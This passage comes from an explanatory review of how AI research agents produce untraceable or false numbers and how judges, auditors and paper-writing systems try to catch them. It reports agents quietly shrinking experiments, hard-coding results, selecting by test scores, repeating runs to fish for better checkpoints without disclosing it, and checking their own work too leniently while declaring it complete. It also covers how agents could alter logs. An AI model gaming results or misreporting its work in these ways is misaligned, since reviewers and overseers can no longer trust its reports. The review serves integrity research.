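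To check whether the systems trained their programs on the test data, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would mean the program had seen the test labels or the system had tested it on other data. The researchers recorded 20 runs for each system.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, scoring 71% when the limit was 70%. Its code showed that it had used only part of the supplied data. On a random subset of 1,000 examples, a perfect program would often score a point above or below the limit by chance. In another run, it generated a synthetic dataset. According to the log, this was for faster training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, which looks unremarkable. The papers from these two runs didn't mention the change of data.

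The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five runs and reported 100% in three of them. In these runs it had used a subset of the data or made up its own, even though the prompt included a script for loading the full dataset. Some of the papers did not disclose this. Luo and colleagues found no run in which either system trained on the test data.

As with the mock data described earlier, the 100% would match the result files, and only the code shows the change of dataset. Someone who knew that the reversed labels limit the possible score could reject the 100% immediately, but readers of an ordinary paper have no such limit to compare a score with.

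Two further tests looked at choices a system makes before it has results. In one, the researchers prepared 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, replaced their names with random codes and asked the system to pick four. The prompt listed a best known score for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Of the datasets that The AI Scientist v2 picked, 47% came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when the prompt left out the scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs where it made a choice.

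In the other test, each system could use two equally valid measures of accuracy. The shape measure gave more weight to rows with many shapes, and the colour measure gave more weight to rows with many colours. The researchers placed the wrong labels so that results would look worse on one measure than on the other. Neither system consistently picked the measure that made its results look better. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the prompt named it first, and usually reported both when the prompt named the colour measure first. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both with measures of its own choice in 16 of 40 runs.

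The last test was whether a system uses test scores to choose what to report. The researchers gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system chose that candidate in 49% of trials, and never chose it when the scores were not swapped.

The manuscript contains the datasets, measures and results that the system chose. It rarely contains the ones it passed over.

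### A model auditor with and without the files

For the detection test, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 research projects for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without. Training on test data and misuse of metrics were too rare in the systems' own output, so the researchers added them by hand. For example, they edited a project's code to include the test data in the training data, and edited its logs to match.

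The auditor was a May 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its prompt described the task and gave rules for recognising one fault. It received either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code, and had to answer yes or no. In the table, a positive verdict means the auditor reported the fault, and a false alarm is a positive verdict on a project without the fault.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Recall, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
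|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

Half of the projects had the fault, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The auditor did no better than that with the paper alone, but did much better on all four faults when it had the files.

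Part of this contrast may come from the design. Luo and colleagues describe planting the training fault by changing the code and logs, but they mention no changes to the paper. If the paper stayed as it was, an auditor who read only the paper could not have done better than chance at telling a faulty project from a sound one. The faults that the systems committed themselves are fairer evidence. For the choice of benchmark, the auditor scored 57.5% without the files and 72.5% with them.

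The test also doesn't show whether the logs or the code helped more, because the auditor received both together.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, where most papers may not have the fault. Suppose one paper in ten has it. Out of 100 papers, the auditor with full access would flag about 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for AI-generated papers. Their results support requiring them, but not letting this auditor decide which papers to reject.

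### What AI reviewers noticed at Agents4Science

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on real submissions to the Agents4Science conference. FabScore labeled 1,027 claims in 38 of the conference's papers as fabricated. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about 142 of those claims, or 13.8%.

The share of faulty claims that the judges flagged depended heavily on the kind of fault. They flagged about half of the claims that rested on the wrong data (14 of 27) and about a third of those where the number did not match the output (38 of 117). They flagged 10% (90 of 883) of the claims where the code did not do what the paper described, which was by far the most common fault.

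Of the 49 reviews that raised a concern about at least one of the claims, 63% did so because the paper contradicted itself, for example by giving different values in two sections. Only two reviews (4%) pointed to a mismatch between the text and the code. Most of these reviewers would therefore have passed a paper whose invented numbers agreed with one another.

The 13.8% somewhat understates how well the reviewers did, because many of the claims share a single faulty script, and a reviewer who overlooks it misses them all. If each of the 38 papers had reviews from all three of the conference's AI reviewers, there were 114 reviews, and 43% of them questioned at least one of the faulty claims. Such a review might at least prompt an editor to ask for the code.

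The coverage figures also depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which decided whether a review had raised a concern about a claim. The same model produced FabScore's verdicts. Its decisions about the reviews are often debatable, for example when a reviewer calls a whole table implausible without naming any number in it.

### A judge that reads the whole working directory

The judge in *Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026, could read each submission's paper, code, logs and result files, which is far more than these reviewers had. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, running in Codex.

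Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, helped write the judge's criteria. They proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, all unpublished as far as they knew, and stated what each study would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and grading criteria, which the scientists corrected with 112 edits. The agents knew these requirements before they started.

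The criteria form a tree of yes-or-no questions in three groups, which cover integrity, completeness, and whether the work meets the standard that the scientist set. To pass a group, a submission must satisfy every criterion in it. The judge graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as satisfied only if at least three of the four gradings found that it was.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity gate. Eleven came from GPT-6 Astra, six from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. Only one submission was complete, and none met the scientist's standard.

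The integrity gate is strict because a paper that fails any one criterion fails the gate. Submissions faced an average of about 18 integrity criteria. An agent with a 90% chance of satisfying each one, independently of the others, would pass all 18 only about 15% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 90% of its integrity criteria and passed on 4 of 15 papers. If the gate had required only 90% of the criteria, GPT-6 Astra would have passed on 13 papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9 each. The other six agents would still have passed on none, so their failures can't be explained by one unlucky criterion per paper.

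Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the judge's 2,376 integrity verdicts by type. The judge had failed 469 of them, nearly all with high confidence.

| What the criterion checks | Share failed |
|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers trace to the record | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had announced | 27% |
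| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| Treatment of baselines is honest | 8% |
| Results are not selectively reported | 5% |
| Values are not hard-coded | 1% |
| The work does not rely on outside code | 1% |

In typical failures, the work resembled the description but did not match it. One paper described an "identical schedule" for all conditions, but the records showed different schedules. Another described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied.

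Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly misreported real work and seldom cheated. The low failure rates at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence for this than the high ones at the top, because the judge may have overlooked some faults. In FabScore's collection of papers from other systems, Chen and colleagues attributed about 7% of claims (roughly 520 of 6,978) to hard-coded or simulated values.

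Submissions from longer runs were no more likely to pass the integrity gate. The median run took 2.3 hours for submissions that passed and 9.2 hours for those that failed, because the slower agents were also the weaker ones. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and allowed for differences between the tasks, run length made no measurable difference.

### The agents' verdicts on their own work

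The agents also had to judge whether they had finished. In early trials they often stopped without a complete submission, so *Into the Unknown* restarted them up to five times in the same workspace. After each restart the agent assessed its files, and the restarts ended once it declared the submission complete. The judge found only one of the 135 submissions complete, so by the judge's standard at most one of these declarations was correct.

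The team then read the transcripts of 64 randomly selected runs. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, either treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepting a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but wrote it down as a limitation or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying again. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

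In one of these runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of kernel (a function at the centre of its method) at two settings. The program that launched the experiments included the kernels at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check for missing runs, but took the list of expected runs from the launch program instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on that result in later reviews.

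Self-checks have a common weakness. If an agent makes a mistake in the experiment and derives the check from the same file, the check will repeat the mistake. A check against the original plan would reveal the mistake.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the completion check failed to run much more often for some of the Claude-based agents. Those agents had less chance to correct themselves, so some of the difference between agents may come from the software around them.

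### Four gradings by the same judge

The judge was usually consistent. All four of its gradings agreed on 90% of the criteria, and its verdict on the integrity gate varied for only 11 of the 135 submissions.

To choose a judge, the team compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code. Each graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict on the integrity gate all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual integrity criteria, at 92.7% compared with 87.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

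Both can be true because a submission passes only if it satisfies every criterion. A changed verdict on one criterion therefore affects the result only when the submission satisfies all the others. Claude Opus 5.5's changes seem to have affected the result more often. The team made GPT-6 Astra the default judge because its verdicts on whole papers were easier to reproduce.

If a judge gives the same score in repeated gradings, it will probably give that score next time, but the score may still be wrong. A judge that overlooks the same log file in every grading will give the same wrong answer four times, and the majority vote will be wrong too. Repetition exposes only errors that vary from one grading to the next. A judge that failed every paper without reading it would be perfectly consistent. Something close to this happened in the comparison, where GPT-6 Astra agreed with itself on all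 52 submissions about whether they passed both the integrity and the completeness gate, because it passed none of them.

The team also looked for evidence that the judge was accurate. It gave the scientists anonymous papers by three of the agents and asked whether each paper had achieved its goal, what its main weaknesses were, and how it compared with their own paper in quality and impact. It then split their answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the judge had reached the same view.

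| Question to the scientists | Criticisms | Covered by the judge's criteria | Of these, judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its main weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| How does it compare with your own paper? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect agreement in the first row is weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than it seems. The comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it can reveal faults that the judge missed but not faults that it reported where none existed, and a judge that failed every paper would also score 100%.

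None of the three questions involved comparing the papers with the logs, so the scientists' answers provide little evidence about the integrity gate, the part of the judge's work that matters most for reported numbers.

### A second judge passes twice as many papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions, three or four from each agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. They kept the official prompt, criteria and grading code. The second judge passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6.

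| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Official judge passes | 5 | 1 |
| Official judge fails | 7 | 17 |

The two judges agreed on 22 submissions, or 73%. Judges with these pass rates would agree on 56% by chance, so Cohen's kappa, by the formula given earlier, is about 0.39. On individual integrity criteria, they agreed 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.38.

On each of the eight disputed submissions, one of the judges must be wrong. Their error rates on these 30 papers therefore add up to at least 27%, however consistent each judge is with itself. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not have people settle the 438 criteria on which the judges disagreed, so it is unclear whether the second judge is too lenient, the official judge is too strict, or both.

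Each judge may favour agents from its own company. Earlier research found that language models can recognise their own output and prefer it. The official judge is an OpenAI model, and 17 of the 21 submissions it passed came from OpenAI's agents. The second judge is an Anthropic model, and its failure rate was furthest below the official judge's for Anthropic's agents.

| Share of integrity criteria failed | OpenAI's agents (8 submissions) | Anthropic's agents (13 submissions) | Agents on open-weight models (9 submissions) |
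|---|---|---|---|
| Official judge | 3.5% | 16.7% | 27.6% |
| Second judge | 1.3% | 8.1% | 23.9% |
| Difference in percentage points | −2.2 | −8.6 | −3.8 |

(Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. Here they are DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.)

The pattern fits favouritism but doesn't establish it. The second judge was more lenient overall, and chance could explain the differences between the groups (p = 0.16 for Anthropic's agents against all the others). OpenAI's agents had failed only 3.5% of their criteria to begin with, so there was also little room for leniency towards them. The second judge removed about half of the failures for Anthropic's agents and nearly two thirds for OpenAI's.

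Even a clear difference would not have settled the question, because the judges also ran in different software with different limits on which files they could open. The second judge graded most of the submissions only once. To separate these causes, someone would have to run both models in the same software on many more papers and have people check the disputed criteria.

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents clearly ahead. There is no obvious reason why an Anthropic model would favour them, so that ranking is more credible than any single pass rate. The figure of "21 of 135" is best read as one judge's result, since a different judge might have passed twice as many.

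### A few headline numbers and all the others

A judge can also leave most of a paper unchecked, even if every check it makes is correct. *Into the Unknown* has about 2.4 criteria per submission for whether numbers can be traced to the record, and a typical submission contains well over a hundred numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their rule-based checker on every submission and got results for 99. In the table, "certified" is the average share of a paper's numbers that the checker could trace to a specific result. The last column shows how often the official judge failed an agent on the criteria for traceable numbers.

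| Agent | Passed integrity gate, of 15 | Papers checked | Numbers certified | Traceability criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 4 | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 7 | 62.8% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 15 | 17.3% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 8 | 13.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 11.5% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 8.6% | 52.8% |
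| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 8.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 12 | 7.8% | 55.6% |

The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's and seldom failed it on whether its numbers were traceable. But the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, about the same share as for agents that never passed the gate. Its eight checked papers contain 1,206 numbers, or about 150 each. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looks up a few headline numbers, which Claude Opus 5.5 reports correctly, but that many of the others are no more traceable than those in the weaker agents' papers.

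They present this as a hypothesis. They read 14 of the uncertified numbers by hand. Some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with other numbers, and some the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. They say that confirming the explanation would require labeling a sample of this agent's claims.

Their argument also assumes that the checker works equally well on every agent's files. As evidence, they report that it certified 50% of the traceable claims in the labelled sample for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the other agents combined. But they drew that sample so that about 40% of its claims were certified, which brings the two figures closer together even if the checker's real recall differs a lot between agents.

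The published rates suggest that the share of traceable numbers the checker certifies differs between agents. The checker certified 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers, and about 92% of certified numbers are traceable. It must have certified at least 58% of that agent's traceable numbers, compared with 34% across all the held-out papers. The difference may be because GPT-5.6 Sol gives its results clearer names.

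The real gap between the two agents could then be much smaller than 63% against 14%. If 60% of the uncertified numbers were traceable for both agents, which is close to the share in the labelled sample, about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers would be traceable and about 64% of Claude Opus 5.5's. More than a third of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers would still lack support, and a judge with two or three traceability criteria per paper could easily miss them.

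## False numbers that agree with the log

An auditor that traces 81.4 in a paper to 0.814 in the log has shown only that the log contains this value under the right name. It may be a number that no program measured, or it may come from a different experiment than the one in the paper. A false number can get into the log in several ways, and each takes different evidence to expose.

### The code writes the result

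Submission 220 to Agents4Science reports that its method, BiCA, has a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5 points. The paper defines this rate as the share of episodes (attempts at a task) that reach the goal within a step limit. Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on the submission, and FabScore traced the number to an evaluation script that sets a base success rate of 0.85 and draws random values around it from a normal distribution.

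The output of such a script looks like that of a real experiment. The draws differ slightly, so they have a mean and a standard deviation, as results from several seeds would. Rerunning the script wouldn't help much, because it would print the same values with the same seed and similar values with a new one, which an auditor could mistake for a successful replication.

An auditor can expose the problem by tracing the printed value back through the code. A measured success rate would be computed from a count of episodes, but this one is computed from a constant and a random number generator. A text search for calls to the generator can speed this up, but someone still has to read what each call does, because most machine learning programs also use random numbers for legitimate purposes, such as shuffling data.

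Two other tests need less reading. One is to replace the trained model with an untrained one and repeat the evaluation. A measured success rate should fall, but a rate drawn at random around 0.85 will stay near that value. The other uses the same arithmetic as GRIM. If each run has 100 episodes, its success rate has to be a whole number of hundredths, so a stored 0.8617 is impossible. Rounding would hide this in the paper, but logs usually keep more decimals.

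Submission 307 is about finding anomalies in networks that change over time. In a section on real datasets, it reports F1 scores 15–30% higher than those of comparable methods. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number.) The code contains no such comparison on real datasets. The scores are hard-coded, and a line with the comment "Our Method" contains the values 0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65. Another comment describes the program as creating synthetic data "for demonstration".

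In this case the program's inputs are evidence too. A program has to open or download a real dataset to test a method on it, so a list of the files it opened would show that the experiment was never run, even if the log looked complete.

The comment suggests the values were placeholders but doesn't show why they ended up in the paper. People also worked on Agents4Science submissions, so a model or a person could have written the line.

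FabScore classifies submission 220 as experiment fabrication and submission 307 as data fabrication, because submission 307 claims to use real data. Across all the papers, Chen and colleagues attributed only about 64 claims to mock data, far fewer than to hard-coded or simulated values. An auditor that checks only whether the dataset is genuine would therefore miss most of these false claims.

### The experiment shrinks or loses a part

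A program can also take a real measurement from a smaller experiment than the paper describes. Suppose the agent in the invented example runs out of memory and trains the image classifier on a tenth of the data. The paper's 81.4 would still match the log, but if the paper doesn't mention the change, readers would assume the classifier was trained on all the data.

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes like this in 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine learning methods. Reproductions are useful here because the original paper specifies what the experiment should contain. The paper's system, ABE-Ralph, guides the agent and checks its work. It begins with a contract, a settings file that lists the claims to test, the datasets, the baselines, the expected results and the computing budget.

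The contract for Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a method for finding text that answers a question, names two datasets and an older search method to beat. The target is to have the right passage among the first 20 results for 78% of questions, and anything from 73% to 80% is acceptable. The time limit is 18 hours on a laptop graphics processor. The contract also allows smaller batches and fewer passes through the training data than in the original study. Cutting an experiment down is therefore a fault only when the agent cuts more than the contract allows or the report doesn't mention the cuts.

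The same distinction applies when a program runs out of memory. ABE-Ralph's rules allow the agent to process fewer images at a time, which takes longer but leaves the experiment much the same. They forbid it to shrink the images from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels, because that would change the problem the model is solving.

Yu and colleagues report that 93% of the 30 runs executed robustly, but only 13 (43%) passed all the checks. The other 17 had 33 faults in total, of five types.

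| Failure type | Runs affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | PatchCore, which finds defects in product images: no scores for locating the defects |
| Silent protocol degradation | 6 | ColBERT, a text search method: training left out the wrong answers that are hardest to reject |
| Method integrity collapse | 5 | DDIM, a faster image generator: the agent never ran the slower method that it should be compared with |
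| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | ViT, an image classifier: on a small dataset it lost to the older networks that it beats in the original paper |
| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | GraphSAGE, a method for network data: the results file used "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

Some of these types of fault are more serious than others. A result saved under an unexpected name can be correct, and a missing score doesn't mislead readers if the report labels it as missing. Five of the 17 runs had only faults of these two types. The other 12 changed the method or the procedure, or reached the opposite conclusion to the original paper.

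Two of those 12 runs show what a comparison with the log would miss. PEGASUS is a text-summarising model that owes much of its performance to pretraining on a very large collection of text. After download errors, the agent instead trained the model from scratch, with three passes through 50,000 examples. It scored 32% below one competitor and 55% below another. Those scores may be accurate for the model the agent trained, but they are very weak evidence of how well the pretrained PEGASUS performs.

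The other run tested PPO, a method for training programs by trial and error. All nine training runs on continuous control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk, crashed. The report still claimed success at continuous control, based on CartPole, a simple balancing task in which the program can only push left or right.

In both cases, the missing evidence is in the settings and the run list, not the results. The PEGASUS settings would show the number of examples and that there was no pretrained model. A list of runs with their exit status would show nine crashes. An auditor can then compare the settings and runs with the original paper or, for new research, with the agent's own plan.

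*Beyond Execution* gives less clear evidence about a component that the agent replaced. Its main example is a system that answers questions from documents it looks up. According to the main text, the part that writes the answers failed to compile, and the agent substituted a text lookup that got matching scores without any training. The appendix describes a different fault in the same part, which answered from the model's memory whenever the search failed. It then got only 1.8% of the answers exactly right, compared with 42.1% when the search worked, and a score that low is itself a sign that something is wrong.

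ABE-Ralph's checks also appear weaker in the appendix than in the main text. There are three:

- The numerical check should compare the results with the original paper's. The procedure in the appendix only confirms that the results file has an entry for each dataset and for the method, whatever the value.
- The logical check uses a language model as a reviewer. In the appendix, it receives the claims and the agent's own report, so it could easily miss a change that the report omits.
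- The code check searches the program for required components. A component that is present but never used could pass. The contract for DPR, one of the 13 clean runs, doesn't list any required components.

The system then assigns failure types by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "oracle". It therefore catches shortcuts more easily when the agent mentions them, even though it is meant to find silent changes. Yu and colleagues give no precision or recall for the verdicts, so the 17 faulty runs are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

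They also tested how much each check contributes by removing its instructions from the agent's prompts. The average score fell by 0.7 points without the numerical instructions, 1.6 without the code instructions and 5.5 without the logic instructions. This fits the idea that comparing numbers is the weakest safeguard, although the score measures the overall quality of the work, not how many shortcuts the system caught.

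### Only the best run reaches the paper

Training the same model twice with different seeds gives slightly different scores. An agent can repeat a run until it gets a high score, then report only that score. Every number is real, and the paper may describe the experiment accurately.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two agents that did this, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Owen and Bye, who work at Epoch AI, tested them with InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a better way to train a language model that has already had its main training. The test compares the agent's method with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

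Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress. In the transcript, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all.

Owen and Bye report that, according to the transcripts, both agents recognised that the repeats would falsely raise their scores. This is stronger evidence of awareness than investigators had in the earlier cases, where they had to infer awareness from the order of events. But Owen and Bye do not determine whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

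Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. The drop combines both corrections, so it doesn't show how much the repeats alone added.

An invented calculation gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Suppose a new training method for the image classifier has no effect at all. Its true mean accuracy is 79.1%, the same as the baseline's, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the runs are independent, the expected best score from n runs is

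E(best of n) = μ + c_n σ

where μ is the true mean, σ is the standard deviation and c_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Runs | c_n | Expected best accuracy | Apparent gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 79.1% | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 80.0% | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 80.6% | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 81.1% | 2.0 points |

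If a paper reports only the best of 20 runs, a useless method appears to gain 1.5 points on average and has about an 89% chance of appearing to gain at least one point. The average of the 20 runs would usually be within 0.4 points of the true score of 79.1%.

If the paper gave 80.6% as the mean, an auditor could call it misattributed, like the 82.4 in the earlier example. But if the paper said only that the method "reaches 80.6%", the claim would be traceable, and a reader would have to know about the 19 other runs to see the problem. Luo and colleagues' controlled test of selection by test score had the same difficulty, because the rejected candidates don't appear in the manuscript.

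When the full list isn't available, someone can rerun the chosen method with new seeds. In the invented example, the new runs would average about 79.1%, and the gain would disappear. Luck matters less when the method is run more times. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post about agents that try to speed up the training of an image classifier, each solution's score comes from 200 runs.

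Hidden test data is another option. In AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 machine learning tasks by the company Bespoke Labs, agents try to raise a validation score that they can see, while a hidden test measures whether their solutions also work on other data. This removes only part of the luck. The hidden test can expose a run that scored well because its model happened to suit the visible examples. But a run may also have had a lucky random start that produced a slightly better model, and only running the method with new seeds can show whether it would produce one that good again.

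The baseline needs to be checked in the same way as the new method. In a contest run by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in as few steps as possible. A public leaderboard had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's verification rule it passed only at 3,290. An agent using the model Kimi K2.7 got to 3,240, which is an improvement of 50 steps under Prime Intellect's rule but would look like only 10 next to the leaderboard figure. A baseline figure that was too high would instead make an agent's gain look larger than it is.

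### The agent controls the record

A list of runs is useful only if it is complete, but in many systems the agent can write to the folder that holds the results. It can overwrite a score, delete a failed run or write a result file directly. It can do so without intending to deceive, for example by running a script that always saves to the same filename and so erases the previous result each time.

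If the main experiment in ABE-Ralph doesn't leave a results file, a later step has the language model recover the numbers from logs and saved models. This can rescue a genuine result, but the auditor may then be comparing the paper with numbers that a language model extracted. That can be hard to detect, because the file looks the same as one written by the experiment.

An altered log may contain no sign of the change. An agent could edit its logs to match its code, as Luo and colleagues did when they planted faults. The paper, code and log would then all agree.

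A record is more reliable if software outside the agent's control creates it. The program that starts each experiment can save the console output as it appears, along with the code, the settings, the start and end times and the exit status. It can store all this where the agent can read but not write. It can also compute a hash of each result file, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.

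In the invented example, the outside record would list all 20 runs, so a reader could see that 80.6% was the best of them. If the agent later changed 0.806 to 0.826 in its own copy of the file, the hash would no longer match. If it replaced the code with a cleaner version for publication, the record would still contain the code that produced the number.

This works only if the agent has no other way to run experiments, such as starting programs on another machine or from an unmonitored terminal. Otherwise, the list may look complete when it isn't. Outside logging would also store the random values from submission 220 as reliably as real measurements, so an auditor would still have to read the code.

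InnovationEval shows why the additional record matters, because the transcripts contained repeated runs that Sol had left out of its write-up. This was an omission, so it doesn't show how often agents alter their logs. Prime Intellect went further by publishing the agents' traces and a ledger of the individual runs, so outsiders can look for omissions.

Reading the logs in full takes a lot of time. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton spent over a hundred hours on the logs while examining why experts had rejected two papers written by agents. A run list is much quicker to read, and comparing the number of runs on it with the number reported in the paper is enough to reveal an undisclosed search for the best score.

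## Writing systems that tie each number to its run

An auditor who starts from a finished paper has to work out which result each number came from. A writing system can record each number's source as it writes the paper, or stop the language model from typing numbers at all.

Many systems rely on instructions instead. *PaperOrchestra* (2026), which describes a framework for writing AI research papers, includes a prompt that gives a single writing agent the experiment logs and forbids it to fabricate results or make claims that the logs don't support. The agent still types every number itself, and similar instructions have not always prevented false ones.

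### Inserting numbers by reference

The simplest mechanism uses the LaTeX macros described earlier. The experiment program saves each result under a descriptive key, and a second program turns the saved results into macros. The language model writes only the name of the macro. In the invented example of the image classifier, the mean accuracy would reach the paper like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
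| Result file | `{"new_method": {"accuracy": {"mean": 0.814}}}` |
| Macro file, written by a program | `\newcommand{\NewMethodMeanAcc}{81.4}` |
| Table row in the manuscript | `New method & \NewMethodMeanAcc \\` |
| Printed table | New method, 81.4 |

The model never handles the digits, so it can't turn 0.814 into 84.1. If someone repeats the experiment and the mean changes, rebuilding the paper updates the table, the abstract and every other mention. If the ablation never ran, its key and macro don't exist, so LaTeX reports an error instead of printing a plausible but invented number such as 80.2.

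The model can still choose the wrong key. If the file also stores the accuracy for each seed, the model can put the macro for the best seed in the column for means, and the paper will report 82.4 as the mean. Misattributed numbers like this were the most common kind of unsupported number in the sample Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled.

*ScientistOne*, a 2026 paper by a Google team, describes real cases of this error. The team compared the main score in papers by The AI Scientist v2 with the score of the program submitted alongside each paper. In four papers, the score came from a different version of the program. The writing model had received summaries of every stage of the search and picked a score from the wrong one. For example, one submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of an ablation. The team describes this as cherry-picking, although one of the four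 papers reported a score worse than the submitted program's.

Macros alone would not have prevented these errors, because the ablation's score would have had a macro too. A safer system would give the writing model only the results of the selected program, or have a program fill in the whole table, as the developers of Jr. AI Scientist did for ablations.

An agent can also bypass the mechanism by typing a number into the text or defining a macro by hand. In *Into the Unknown*, one agent ran a final check before declaring its paper finished, and the check reported 355 "real" macros and no "fallback" ones. The check counted the lines in the macro file that contained each of two LaTeX commands. It did not compare any value with a result file, so a macro with an invented value would have counted as real. A better check would delete the macro file, regenerate it from the results, and search the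 text for numbers typed by hand.

A hard-coded result passes through all of this unchanged.

### Links from the number to the code

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early system that lets readers trace a number back to its source. It takes a dataset and guides OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, through the analysis and the writing.

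The system records which lines of code produced each output file and which file supplied each table. Before the model writes the results section, the system labels every number in the material it gives the model. The model must wrap each number it writes in a link to the matching label. A program then checks that every number has a link and that the link's target matches the label. If the check fails, the program sends the model instructions on what to correct.

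For a calculated value, the model writes a formula and an explanation, and the system computes the answer. In the invented example, the formula for the gain over the baseline would be 100 × (0.814 − 0.791), with a link on each accuracy, and the paper would print 2.3. An auditor then doesn't have to guess which stored values the model combined. The model can still write the wrong formula for the sentence, but readers can see the formula in an appendix and click through from there to the table, the output file and the lines of code.

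If a value is missing, the model has to write "[unknown]". When the system finds this or another placeholder, it abandons the entire run. This wastes the work already done, but it keeps a recognised placeholder from reaching a finished paper.

Ifargan and colleagues read the system's papers and checked the analyses by hand. In ten papers where the system chose its own research question, all the tables represented the analysis correctly, but two had fundamental errors in the analysis or its interpretation. When the team asked the system to repeat a published study that compared several prediction models, it failed in 90% of runs, but in only 10–20% when there were fewer models to compare.

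The team produced those papers before it added the links, so these figures don't measure how well the links work. It later made a smaller set of linked papers but gives no separate error rate for them. The link check would also have missed many of the errors, because a correct link doesn't fix a poor analysis or a wrong conclusion, although it may help a reader find the problem.

### Evidence tags that the writer has to satisfy

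ScientistOne, the Google team's own system, checks claims about methods and earlier research as well as numbers. Its writing model first produces an outline in which every factual claim has a tag naming its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log, an entry in a score file or a citation.

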